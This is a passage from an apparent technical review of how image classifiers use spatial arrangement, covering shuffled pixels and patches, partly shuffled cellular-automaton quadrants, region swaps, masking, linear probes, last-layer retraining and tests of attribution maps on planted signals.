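They also extended the spatial shuffle to earlier layers. Accuracy was still 71.44% with the last 54% of the layers shuffled in both training and test, but it fell to 57.05% with 77%. In VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers, these are the last seven and the last ten layers. Receptive fields help to explain the results. CIFAR images are 32 pixels wide, and in the standard design a unit's receptive field is 10 pixels wide after three layers and 32 pixels wide after six. Shuffling the last seven layers therefore leaves the network with detectors that can cover the full width of the image. Shuffling the last ten leaves it with detectors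 for patterns up to 10 pixels wide, and it loses the information about where those patterns were and which of them occurred together.

The same arithmetic makes the 74.07% less surprising. In the standard design, the last three convolutional layers work on grids of only two by two values, so there is little spatial order left to disrupt.

### One permutation for every image

Shuffling the pixels of the image itself is more disruptive, because it breaks up patterns before the first filter can detect them. Ivan applied the same pixel permutation to all training and test images and trained a network modelled on VGG16. For comparison, he trained a fully connected network built from the last layers of the same design. The images were handwritten digits (MNIST), small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small colour photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10).

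| Images | Convolutional, normal | Convolutional, permuted | Fully connected, normal | Fully connected, permuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5% | 98.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.3% | 89.6% | 91.0% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.9% | 57.3% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

The permutation lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by about one percentage point on digits and more than 31 on photographs. On all three collections, the network then did slightly worse than the fully connected one, so the filters, which had been a large advantage, were now a small handicap. Repeated training runs gave the same pattern. The high entanglement between blocks of rearranged inputs, discussed above, is one reason to expect this result.

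Still, 57.3% is far above the 10% that guessing would give. With a fixed permutation, each position always shows the same part of the scene, so a network can learn, for example, that certain scattered positions tend to be blue in pictures of ships. The networks trained on normal and permuted photographs both did best on ships and cars and most often confused cats with dogs. Ivan correlated the two networks' predictions for each class and found an average correlation of 0.87.

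Part of the loss came from filters that covered too small an area. Ivan replaced the stack of convolutional layers with two layers of dilated filters, which leave gaps between the pixels they sample. A four-by-four filter that takes every fourth pixel spans 13 pixels in each direction. This network reached 62% on permuted CIFAR-10, better than either of the others but still far below the 88.9% on normal photographs. A single layer of eight-by-eight filters didn't get past 60%.

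Even a milder shuffle, which rearranged a four-by-four grid of patches, each eight pixels wide, lowered accuracy substantially. When pixels could move only a limited distance, accuracy fell quickly as that distance grew, eventually reaching the level of a full permutation. Colour made up for some of the lost structure. A network that saw only one of the three colour channels lost about two points of accuracy on normal photographs but considerably more on shuffled ones.

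Despite these results, a convolutional network can learn to undo a permutation. Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing*, trained a ConvMixer to restore permuted images. A ConvMixer is a convolutional network that keeps its grid the same size in every block. When all images were permuted the same way, it restored digits and clothing almost perfectly. On CIFAR-10, the restored images improved with more layers, more feature maps and larger filters. The network worked nearly as well when the filters that combine neighbouring positions kept their random starting weights and training changed only how it combined feature maps at each position.

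The ConvMixer had two advantages over Ivan's network. It never pooled, so it didn't discard the location of a value early on, and it was trained on the correct value of every pixel instead of one class label per image. The 57.3% therefore comes from one design trained on class labels, and a different network or a more detailed target might do better.

None of this helps when every image has its own permutation. Zhang and colleagues' networks still fitted such training images perfectly, but they could also fit random labels, so a perfect training score is evidence of memorisation. Only accuracy on new images can show that a network has learned something about the classes.

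### Patches that stay whole

A network can learn from even very small patches if the relations between neighbouring pixels identify the class. The best recent example is *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models*, in which Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell which of four image generators had made a picture. All four generators received the same prompts, so a picture's subject did not help identify its generator.

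Researchers trained a ResNet-50 from random weights on 12,800 images and tested it on 3,200 images of kinds of objects that weren't in the training images. They then cut the 224-pixel-wide images into square patches, shuffled the patches, and trained and tested a new network for each patch size. Random guessing would give 25% accuracy.

| Width of a patch | Patches per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
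| Not shuffled | 1 | 100.00% |
| 32 pixels | 49 | 99.43% |
| 16 pixels | 196 | 97.02% |
| 8 pixels | 784 | 92.49% |

Even with 784 pieces in random positions, the network made an error on only about one image in 13.

This is a favourable case because the evidence in these images is unusually fine-grained and plentiful. Peng and colleagues computed 38 measurements of each picture's texture, which contain no information about its layout, and a small fully connected network identified the generator from them 99.76% of the time. A ResNet-50 still reached 84.74% accuracy on pictures shrunk to two by two pixels, so coarse colour alone is enough to identify the generator most of the time. People found the differences hard to see, choosing correctly between two generators 62.61% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

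Zeng, Yin and Liu earlier reported a similar contrast in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024), where networks had to identify which dataset a photograph came from. Shuffling pixels lowered accuracy sharply, while shuffling patches had little effect.

A study of a related task seems to contradict these results. In *When Semantics Regulate*, Chu, You and colleagues (2025) trained five detectors to tell real photographs from generated images, and tried shuffling the patches during training. Only the detector built on CLIP, a model first trained on a huge number of captioned images, improved. The other four, two convolutional networks and two transformer-based detectors, got worse or failed to converge on a working solution. Chu and colleagues suggest that networks without CLIP's earlier training depend on a picture's overall layout to learn anything, so shuffling makes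 training collapse.

That can't be true in general, since Peng and colleagues' ResNet-50 also started from random weights and learned well. The teams' different aims explain part of the conflict. Peng and colleagues tested their networks on the same generators they had trained on, while Chu and colleagues wanted detectors that generalise to unfamiliar generators. A network can learn the traces that one generator leaves in small patches without learning to recognise another's.

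Shuffling lowered the accuracy of their own CLIP-based method from nearly 100% to 97% on images from the generator used in training, but raised it from 65% to 87.4% on images from one unfamiliar generator.

The failures to converge are harder to explain this way, because a network that can't fit its training images has a problem other than poor generalisation. The cause could be the training settings or the new edges between patches, which may mask faint traces of a generator. Since two of the four detectors that did badly were transformer-based, the result is at best weak evidence of a problem specific to convolution.

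### Moving features without cutting them

Shuffling image patches cuts through eyes, wheels and letters as well as moving them, so a drop in accuracy could come from the damaged parts or from their new arrangement. Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2023), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, separated the two effects by scrambling features inside the network.

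They first trained a base network whose units had small receptive fields, between 11 and 95 pixels wide in images of 224 pixels, and then froze its weights. A second network learned to classify the image from the features the base network detected, arranged either in their proper places or in one fixed random order. All the features at a location moved together, whereas in Fan and colleagues' experiment each feature map had its own order.

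When the features kept their original positions, the second network improved on the base network. The gain was large for hand-drawn sketches when the receptive fields were small, and modest for photographs of animals and for ImageNet. A control network that couldn't combine different locations gained only slightly, so the improvement came from the arrangement of the parts, not the extra layers. Scrambling the features during training reduced the gain on sketches and removed it on both sets of photographs.

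This agrees with Ivan's result for pixels. A network with three-by-three filters made little use of the arrangement once related features were far apart, even though the order was the same for every image and the network didn't have to learn the features.

Farahat and colleagues also scrambled the features only at test, after training the networks with them in place. Accuracy collapsed on sketches but fell only a little on animals. In a control, they moved features only between neighbouring locations. Accuracy fell much less, so the large drops came from losing the overall arrangement, not from scrambling itself.

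For each class, they divided the network's score after scrambling by its score before. With 11-pixel receptive fields, this ratio ranged from 0.61 to 0.96 across the animal classes and from 0.05 to 0.91 across ImageNet classes. The least affected classes included zebras, brain coral and fields of rapeseed, which have distinctive surfaces. The most affected included water towers, electric locomotives and horse carts.

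Networks therefore learn spatial arrangement when the task requires it, but largely don't need it when small parts are enough. Even for sketches, receptive fields wider than 47 pixels brought little further improvement. A 47-pixel square covers about 4% of the picture.

### Networks trained on normal photographs

Early work suggested that normally trained networks should tolerate shuffling well. In 2019, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge introduced BagNets, convolutional networks that score small patches of an image separately and then combine the scores, ignoring where the patches were. As Fan and colleagues recount, a BagNet with patches of 33 by 33 pixels gave competitive results on ImageNet. Brendel and Bethge also found that when they scrambled the images given to an ordinary VGG-16, its top-5 accuracy (how often the right class is among the network's five best guesses) fell by only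 slightly more than ten points.

In the same year, Geirhos and colleagues published *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, which used images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. People tended to classify these images by shape, while convolutional networks tended to classify them by texture. A network that relies on texture needs little information about the position of each patch, so the two papers support the same conclusion.

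Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute that reading. They object that the borrowed textures still contained pieces of outline, and that the texture covered the background as well as the object, which gave the networks more evidence for it. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. More broadly, they argue that a choice between two conflicting cues doesn't show how well a network would do without one of them.

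They therefore weakened one cue at a time. To disrupt shape, they cut photographs of objects from 16 broad classes into a grid and shuffled the pieces. Twenty people also took the test and saw each picture for a fifth of a second. The table gives the share of normal accuracy that people and some of the convolutional networks kept.

| | 3 × 3 grid, pieces about 75 pixels wide | 6 × 6 grid, pieces about 37 pixels wide |
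|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% |
| MobileNetV3 | 80% | 22% |

The standard ResNet-50 handled nine large shuffled pieces but failed on 36 smaller ones. It kept 80% of its accuracy when Burgert and colleagues smoothed away fine texture, so they concluded that it relied mainly on local shape, meaning the outlines of an object's parts. They counted an answer as correct only if the network gave the correct class a probability above 50%. Accepting the most probable class instead raised the 28% to 36%, still a large loss.

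The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture, so the difference between 28% and 62% must come from training. One possible reason is that many modern training recipes include CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another, creating abrupt borders and misplaced parts. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such techniques may resemble their shuffles.

The training settings fit this idea. All the convolutional networks that kept more than 60% of their accuracy on the finer grid had been trained with CutMix, compared with only one of the five that kept less than 45%. These networks also differ in many other ways, so a proper test would train one design with and without CutMix. If the idea is right, the newer networks' better scores come partly from training on broken-up images.

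### How much the edges matter

Shuffling patches also creates a grid of artificial lines across the picture, and these lines might themselves cause a network to fail. To test the effect of the lines alone, Burgert and colleagues copied strips two pixels wide from the borders of the shuffled patches and laid them over the unshuffled image.

| Network and grid | Accuracy kept with lines only | Accuracy kept with pieces shuffled |
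|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard, 4 × 4 | 81% | 55% |
| ResNet-50, standard, 8 × 8 | 54% | 7% |
| ResNet-50, modern, 4 × 4 | 87% | 84% |
| ResNet-50, modern, 8 × 8 | 55% | 34% |
| ConvNeXtV2, 4 × 4 | 96% | 86% |
| ConvNeXtV2, 8 × 8 | 91% | 35% |

Shuffling lowered accuracy more than the lines did in every case, so Burgert and colleagues are right that the lines can't explain the whole effect. But the lines could explain much of it. On the eight-by-eight grid, the lines alone lowered the standard ResNet-50's accuracy about half as much as the full shuffle did. On the four-by-four grid, they produced most of the drop that shuffling did for the modern ResNet-50. The lines also interrupt real outlines, so some of their effect comes from lost shape. Even so, a normally trained network's score on shuffled patches understates how well it can use the contents of the patches.

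Networks did much better on images shuffled in another way. In *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification*, Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025) divided each image into 32 irregular cells and filled every cell with a randomly chosen part of the same image. On 16 classes, a normally trained ResNet101 classified 84.8% of these images correctly, and a large ConvNeXt 96.9%. The average cell has about the same area as a square 40 pixels wide, which is close to the size of the pieces in the six-by-six grid. The standard ResNet-50 kept only 28% of its accuracy on that grid.

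The shuffling method differs, as do the networks and images. Irregular cells vary in size, so some show larger parts of an object, and they don't form a regular grid. Heinert and colleagues' method can also repeat one part of a picture in several cells and omit another, rather than rearranging a fixed set of pieces.

The two teams also disagree about texture. When Heinert and colleagues removed texture by spreading colour along edges over thousands of steps, ResNet101 recognised only 32.6% of the images, and they concluded that convolutional networks prefer texture. Burgert and colleagues used a gentler filter and concluded the opposite. Each team compared the damage from one way of removing shape with that from one way of removing texture, so the answer depends on how strong each treatment is. Neither result shows that a network must use one cue or the other.

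The dispute matters less for automaton images. A rule produces the same kind of local pattern throughout the image, without any outlined object, so "texture" and "local shape" would describe the same evidence.

### From patches to shuffled rows

None of these experiments used automata or reordered whole rows, but we can calculate how much of an automaton's rule the shuffles they did use would preserve. Shuffling a 50-by-50 image from rule 90 in patches of 10 by 10 cells would leave 72 cells in each patch with all three of their neighbours in the row above. This would preserve 1,800 of the image's 2,450 possible checks against the rule, or 73%. Patches of five by five cells would preserve 49%, and patches of two by two would preserve none except by chance.

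Reordering the rows of a quadrant is like cutting it into strips one cell high. No rule 90 check fits inside such a strip, so the only checks that survive, about 4%, are those whose two rows happen to stay together. Peng and colleagues' 92.49% result is therefore no reason to expect a network to learn much from shuffled rows under rule 90.

It would also matter whether every image had the same row order. If it did, a network could in principle learn which distant rows belong together, as the ConvMixer learned where each pixel belonged. The results with fixed permutations suggest that a classifier with small filters would gain little from the fixed order. If each image had a new order, even the ConvMixer's solution would not work.

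Lei and colleagues' retrained networks, like those of Ivan and of Peng and colleagues, could adapt all their filters to the shuffled quadrants. Their fine-tuned networks do not fully fit either of the two questions at the start of this section, because only the last layers were trained on shuffled quadrants. The filters in the earlier layers may not have passed on the weak order left in a shuffled quadrant, even if a fully trained network of the same design could have learned to detect it.

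## Whether a trained network uses a weaker region

Researchers can study what a trained network does with a shuffled quadrant without an attribution map. They can change the quadrant and measure the output, or look for the quadrant's evidence in the network's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. These tests concern three different claims about evidence. It is present if the region contains it, decodable if a simple classifier can recover it from the activations, and used if it changes the network's output.

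If a network uses some evidence, that evidence must be decodable from its last activations, because the output is a simple function of them. Decodable evidence must also be present in the input. But evidence can be present without being decodable, or decodable without being used. For example, a quadrant of shuffled rows from a rule 90 image contains almost 1 bit of information about the class, but a network may compute nothing from it, or may compute something that its last layer ignores. Lei and colleagues' first explanation covers both cases.

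### Swapping the region

In a region swap, the experimenter replaces one region of an image with the same region from an image of the opposite class. If the network uses the evidence there, its output should move towards the opposite class on average. The best scale for measuring this is the log-odds,

L = ln [p / (1 − p)],

where p is the probability of the automaton class. With two classes, L is the automaton class's lead. The effect of the region is the average fall in L when the region is swapped.

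When accuracy is close to 100%, it can't measure this effect. In the counting network described earlier, the lead rises from −9.2 to 9.2 as a noise quadrant becomes an intact rule 90 quadrant. Shuffled rows provide about 11 more agreeing checks than noise, which add about 0.7 to the lead. Replacing the shuffled rows with noise would therefore lower the lead from 9.2 to 8.5, and the network would still classify the image correctly with almost the same confidence. The effect of a single swap would vary by about 1.3 in either direction, because noise quadrants differ by chance, but the average of 1,000 swaps would have a standard error of about 0.04.

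A swap can miss redundant evidence, so the experimenter should do it twice, once with the intact quadrant in place and once with that quadrant replaced by noise. The two results should agree if the regions' contributions add up. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found that contributions roughly add up on Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures of land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. A picture's class score was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. A network whose pooling layers keep only the larger of two responses may behave differently.

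Even a clear effect doesn't show which evidence the network used. Under rule 4, for example, swapping in noise removes the stripes but also makes the quadrants more equal in brightness, and the network could be responding to either change.

### Grey and black patches

Covering the region with grey or black is simpler than swapping it, but the network may never have seen such a patch. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2023) tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs with increasing numbers of 16-by-16-pixel patches covered. The table gives the network's accuracy averaged over all levels of covering.

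| Method | Random patches first | Most important patches first |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 18% | 34% |
| Grey | 24% | 37% |
| Layer masking | 58% | 48% |

Covering random patches with black or grey hurt the network's performance more than covering the most important patches first, even though losing the important patches should hurt it most. This happened because randomly scattered squares make a photograph look like a maze or a crossword, and the network often classified it as one.

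Layer masking, Balasubramanian and Feizi's alternative, restored the expected order. It carries the mask through the network along with the image. Before each layer of filters, it fills the edge of the hidden area with averages of neighbouring values so that the filters don't detect a false border. It also discards outputs that depend only on hidden pixels.

The shape of a mask can also reveal what it hides, as when a sunglasses-shaped patch still suggests sunglasses. A black patch over a prairie grouse often led the network to predict "black grouse". These problems also affect LIME, which works by hiding parts of an image. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the similarity between LIME's scores and the object's outline was 0.02 with black patches, 0.08 with grey patches and 0.25 with layer masking. Masking may therefore be another reason LIME failed on the quadrants.

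A network can even treat an empty region as evidence. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that a network trained to tell 0 from 1 may classify a blank area as a 1, because a 1 usually has fewer white pixels. *What is Missing?* (2026) describes a similar problem in skin images, where coloured patches appeared alongside benign growths. A network trained to ignore the patches where they appeared could still treat their absence as a sign of malignancy.

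In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) suggest that part of the distortion is a general shift towards one class. In one example, a model correctly labelled a brain scan "tumor", but labelled it "healthy" when they masked irrelevant areas, although the tumour was still visible. They measure this bias by how much the model's class frequencies differ between masked and unmasked images, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They reduce it by replacing the model's class scores z with Wz + b, and fitting W and b so that its outputs on masked images match its outputs on the originals.

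Their image model was a vision transformer. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) notes that a transformer can leave out some patches, while a convolutional network has to process something in their place.

Masks can still give useful comparisons if they all cover the same area. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) masked an eighth of each image. Masking the regions that contributed most to the intended task lowered accuracy more than masking random regions in all but one combination of network and dataset.

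A swap is safer because the replacement comes from images like those in training. In the quadrant experiment, the network has also seen borders between quadrants, and in the random layout it has seen noise in every position. The only new feature is that an automaton image would contain two quadrants of noise instead of one.

### A region on its own

The region-alone test keeps one region and replaces everything else. For the quadrants, the natural replacement is noise, so the test places a quadrant of shuffled rows in a negative image. In the counting network, this would raise the log-odds from −9.2 to about −8.5. The network would still classify the image as negative with high confidence, even though it had used the evidence in the quadrant. So, as with a swap, the experimenter should measure the change in log-odds instead of checking whether the answer changes.

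Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found that a network can classify an image confidently from a very small part of it. They repeatedly masked the pixel whose removal lowered the network's confidence least, looking for the smallest set of remaining pixels that kept it at least 99% confident. On CIFAR-10, these sets averaged less than 5% of the image. People shown 5% of the pixels, chosen the same way, identified only 19.2% of the images.

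The results for ResNet18 show how much depends on the particular network:

| Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 95.2% |
| Full | 5% of pixels, chosen using this network | 94.8% |
| Full | 5% of pixels, chosen using another ResNet18 | 25.8% |
| Full | Random 5% of pixels | 10.1% |
| Random 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels | 51.3% |

Two networks with the same design and training data could therefore need very different fragments. New networks trained only on chosen pixels reached about 95%. Carter and colleagues take this as evidence that the pixels contain real statistical patterns. However, a trained network had guided the choice of pixels to support its answer, so their positions may reveal the class, as the outline of a mask can. A quadrant avoids this problem because the experimenter chooses it in advance.

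A network can respond to a region shown alone but give it little weight when stronger evidence is also present. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds pictures in which the background always matched the bird, its accuracy on the worst group of test pictures, such as water birds on land, was 38.4%. On a plain grey background, the same network's worst-group accuracy was 94%. It could recognise the birds but often followed the background when the two disagreed. In the quadrant experiment, a network could similarly respond to shuffled rows in noise but give the intact quadrant far more weight.

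### Removing a region and retraining

Another way to deal with unfamiliar images is to train a new network on them. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced between 10% and 90% of the pixels in ImageNet's training and test images with the average colour. They trained five ResNet-50 networks from random weights on each version.

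With a random 90% of the pixels replaced, new networks trained on the damaged images reached 63.5% accuracy, compared with 76.7% on complete images. A network trained on complete images got 0.5% on the damaged ones. Most of its drop in accuracy therefore came from the images looking unfamiliar, since the remaining pixels still contained enough information for much higher accuracy.

But the retrained networks may have learned evidence that the original one ignored. In Carter and colleagues' experiment, the original ResNet18 could not use the random pixels, while a retrained one reached 51.3% accuracy on them. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the original, and that when evidence is redundant, accuracy may not drop until every copy is removed.

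The remove-and-retrain test was designed to compare attribution methods. In the original study, gradient maps, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation identified important pixels no better than a random ranking. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) later reported that the test has a persistent bias towards blurry maps, so its results for particular methods are open to question.

For the quadrants, removing the shuffled rows and retraining would reveal little, because the intact quadrant would keep accuracy near 100%. A more useful test would be to replace the intact quadrant with noise and train a new network on what remains, or on the shuffled rows alone. If the new network succeeded, that would show the design can learn from shuffled rows, but not whether Lei and colleagues' networks had done so.

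### Linear probes

A linear probe looks for evidence inside the original network. The experimenter freezes the network's weights, records a layer's activations a for many images, and trains a simple classifier on them:

P(class | a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·a + b))).

Only w and b change during this training. If the probe classifies new images well, a weighted sum can decode the evidence from that layer.

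Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on drawings that varied in shape, colour and texture. When two of these features each identified the class perfectly, one was always much easier to decode from the trained network. Colour was easier to decode than shape, and shape was easier to decode than texture. The feature that was easier to decode after training had also been easier to decode from the untrained network. The other feature sometimes became harder to decode during training, so the networks had partly suppressed it.

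They also gave small fully connected networks a choice between an easy feature and a parity, the kind of relation that rule 90 uses. The networks preferred the easy feature even when it agreed with the label only 80% of the time and the parity agreed 90% of the time. A probe could reliably decode the parity only when the network was using it, and non-linear probes did little better. A single input number, however, was about 80% decodable even when irrelevant to the task. A network may therefore preserve information about individual cells of a rule 90 quadrant without computing whether they obey the rule.

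Kirichenko and colleagues got more encouraging results with pictures made of two halves, like Shah and colleagues' digits and vehicles. The upper half showed a 0 or a 1, and the lower half showed one of two digits, types of clothing or types of vehicle that were harder to tell apart. When the halves always matched in training, a ResNet-20 relied entirely on the upper digit and got 0% accuracy on pictures in which the halves disagreed. A probe could still decode the lower half with high accuracy when that half showed digits or clothes.

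Some of that success came from filters the network had learned for the upper digit. As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network only on the upper digits and then fitted a probe for the lower half. The probe scored 92.5% for lower digits, 92.1% for clothes and 61.4% for vehicles. Training on both halves, with the halves perfectly matched, raised the score for lower digits to 99% but left the scores for clothes and vehicles about the same. The network had therefore learned something extra about the lower digits but apparently little or nothing about the vehicles.

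This changed when the training data contained a few exceptions, with the upper digit matching the class in only 99% of pictures. The lower half was then almost as decodable as if the network had trained on it alone, even for vehicles. The quadrant experiment had no such exceptions, because every automaton image contained an intact quadrant.

A probe for the shuffled rows would need the same kind of precaution. If the intact quadrant still indicated the class, the probe could use that quadrant to predict it. The experimenter would have to fill the intact quadrant with noise or vary the two quadrants independently.

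### Retraining the last layer

Last-layer retraining uses a probe as a new classifier. The experimenter replaces the final layer with one trained on images in which the easy cue no longer predicts the class. The earlier layers stay fixed, so any improvement must come from weighting existing features differently.

In Kirichenko and colleagues' main Waterbirds test, the background matched the bird in 95% of training pictures. Last-layer retraining raised accuracy on the worst group from 74.9% to 92.9%. In a test with coloured digits, where colour always matched the class during training, the same retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 77.3%. A network trained without any link between colour and class reached 94.5%.

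Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used the same procedure to compare training methods in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. Accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with a method designed to protect small groups. After they retrained the last layer, it was 91.1% with ordinary training and 90.0% with the group-protecting method. That method had improved how the network weighted its features without improving the features themselves.

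High decodability doesn't prove that a network learned a feature from the task, however. Izmailov and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with no training on Waterbirds except in the new last layer, already reached 88.2%. Kirichenko and colleagues separated the two sources of features on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the task was to recognise blond hair. These are worst-group accuracies after last-layer retraining:

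| Training of the earlier layers | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| The task only | 53.9% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet, then the task | 92.9% | 88.3% |

Most of the useful bird features came from ImageNet. Training on the task added much more to the hair features than to the bird features. Waterbirds has only about 4,800 training pictures, which may be too few to teach a network good bird features from scratch.

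Lei and colleagues' fine-tuned networks kept the ImageNet filters unchanged, so a probe on the convolutional layers would give the same result before and after training on automata. It could show whether those filters preserved evidence from the shuffled rows, but not what the network learned from the automata. In GoogleNet, only the final layer changed, so one should test how much weight that layer gave to the evidence. VGG19 has three fully connected layers, and a probe between them could find newly learned features.

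Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why retraining the last layer works even when the new data seem as unbalanced as the old. They found that it helped mainly when the new data had a better balance between groups, and gave no improvement over ordinary training when the balance was the same. Their experiments didn't support their initial hypothesis that fresh images helped because the network hadn't already fitted them. For the quadrants, retraining the last layer on more images with an intact quadrant would therefore probably change little.

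Retraining the last layer may not be enough, even with balanced data. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical data and found that it could help the worst group but remained susceptible to misleading cues. Kirichenko and colleagues tried to make an ImageNet network classify by shape instead of texture. Retraining its last layer on pictures with altered textures raised the share of shape-based choices only from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such pictures gave 81.4%.

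### Not learned, or learned but given little weight

The shortcut account can therefore mean either that a network never builds a detector for the weaker evidence or that it has one whose response has little influence on the output. A swap with no effect is compatible with both. In both kinds of two-part picture, the network followed the upper digit completely, but it had learned to distinguish the lower digits and had apparently learned little about the vehicles.

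The partly shuffled quadrants are more like the pairs of digits, because the same filters can respond to the intact pattern and its damaged copies. A missing detector is therefore an unlikely explanation when rows are shuffled under rule 4. Under rule 90, the network may have a detector that responds too weakly to matter, or it may lack the new features needed to detect rows that have moved apart.

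## Whether attribution maps register weak signals known to be used

Swapping a region can show that a network uses it, but not whether an attribution map would have revealed this. To test the maps, researchers plant a signal that a network has to use and check whether the map highlights it. No method in these tests finds the signal reliably, even when the network's accuracy is nearly perfect. Maps are especially unreliable for signals that change position between images or depend on relations between pixels. A partly shuffled quadrant provides only weak evidence to the network, but only a few experiments vary the strength of the signal.

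### Forcing a network to use a signal

Even when researchers plant a signal, it is hard to be certain what a network uses. Adebayo and colleagues (2020) trained networks to tell dogs from birds in pictures where the background always matched the animal. Because the networks did well on backgrounds alone, the researchers concluded that a correct map should highlight the background. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained a network on the same data and found that it also did well on the animals alone. The network could have used either one, so a map that highlighted the animal could have been right. Zhou, Booth and colleagues raised a similar objection to *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019), which had concluded that some methods are more likely than others to highlight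 unimportant features.

Zhou and colleagues removed the redundancy by changing the labels. They kept each picture's label with probability r and flipped it otherwise, then altered part of the picture according to its new label. With r = 0.5, the original content has no relation to the new label, so a network with over 95% accuracy must be using the alteration.

The researchers trained 100 ResNet-34 networks on pairs of similar bird species. Only one class in each pair had an alteration, which was a watermark, a blur, pixel noise, or a change in brightness or hue. Seventy per cent of the networks passed 95% accuracy. For these, the researchers computed the altered region's share of the total attribution (the same measure as fractional importance), which should have been close to 100%.

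None of the five methods tested reached that consistently. The best was SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. On average, it gave 69% of the attribution to a region that covered 40% of the image, and the other 31% to pixels with no evidence about the class. A pixel inside the region therefore got about 3.3 times as much attribution as one outside.

The attribution methods often detected a watermark in the images that had one more easily than its absence in the other class. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network detects the watermark and predicts the other class by default. Lei and colleagues avoided this problem because they mapped only automaton images, which contain the pattern.

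In text, attention weights can barely register a signal that the model needs. Zhou and colleagues altered beer reviews so that only the articles, "a" or "the", indicated the class. They examined the attention weights, which control how much each word contributes inside the network. Over 11 training runs, all with more than 97% accuracy, articles received an average of 10.3% of the attention, slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

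Some researchers judge maps by general quality scores instead of planted signals, but these scores can mislead. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, found that a map with the same value at all but two pixels did about as well as real maps on two common scores. One of those scores is how far the network's confidence falls when the image is multiplied by the map. A uniform map at half strength only darkens the image, so the network can often still recognise it.

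### Signals that move from image to image

The closest parallel to the random layout is in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021). Each image had two blocks, one above the other. One block contained a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the class, and the other contained a pattern of lines that was the same in both classes. The digit was randomly placed in the top or bottom block.

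A ResNet18 and a fully connected network both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the uninformative block almost never changed their predictions. Their gradient maps still highlighted both blocks, but highlighted only the digit when it was always at the top. Shah and colleagues call this effect "feature leakage" because the map for one image also highlights places where the evidence appears in other images.

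A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an input has ten numbers. One of the first five is 1 or −1, which gives the class, and the other nine are 0. The function

f = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

classifies every input correctly. Its gradient is 1 for each of the first five numbers, so saliency gives each of them 20%, even though four of them are empty. The gradient correctly shows that a signal in any of those places would change the output, but it doesn't show where the signal is now.

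A linear function can't avoid this, because its gradient is the same for every input. A network with a hidden layer could, but Shah and colleagues proved that, for a version of this task, one of the solutions that separate the classes by the widest margin has equal gradients everywhere the signal can appear and zero gradients elsewhere. When they trained a network with 10,000 hidden units on the ten-number task, it reached 100% accuracy and its gradients showed this pattern. The theorem covers only very wide, fully connected networks, but the ResNet18 result shows that convolutional networks leak too.

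The two experiments gave similar results:

| Position of the evidence | Digit and uninformative block | Four quadrants, fine-tuned networks |
|---|---|---|
| The same in every image | the map highlights only the digit | the shares follow the expected ranking |
| Random | the map highlights both blocks | only the intact quadrant is above 25% |

Leakage could therefore explain why the ranking disappeared in the random layout, even if the networks still used the partial information. The counting network described earlier leaks in this way, since it has sizeable gradients in all four quadrants. The leakage in the fine-tuned networks must have been incomplete, since the intact quadrant still stood out. Multiplying the gradient by the input removes leakage in the ten-number example, where the empty places are 0, but would not remove it in a noise quadrant, where about half the cells are 1 under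 rule 90.

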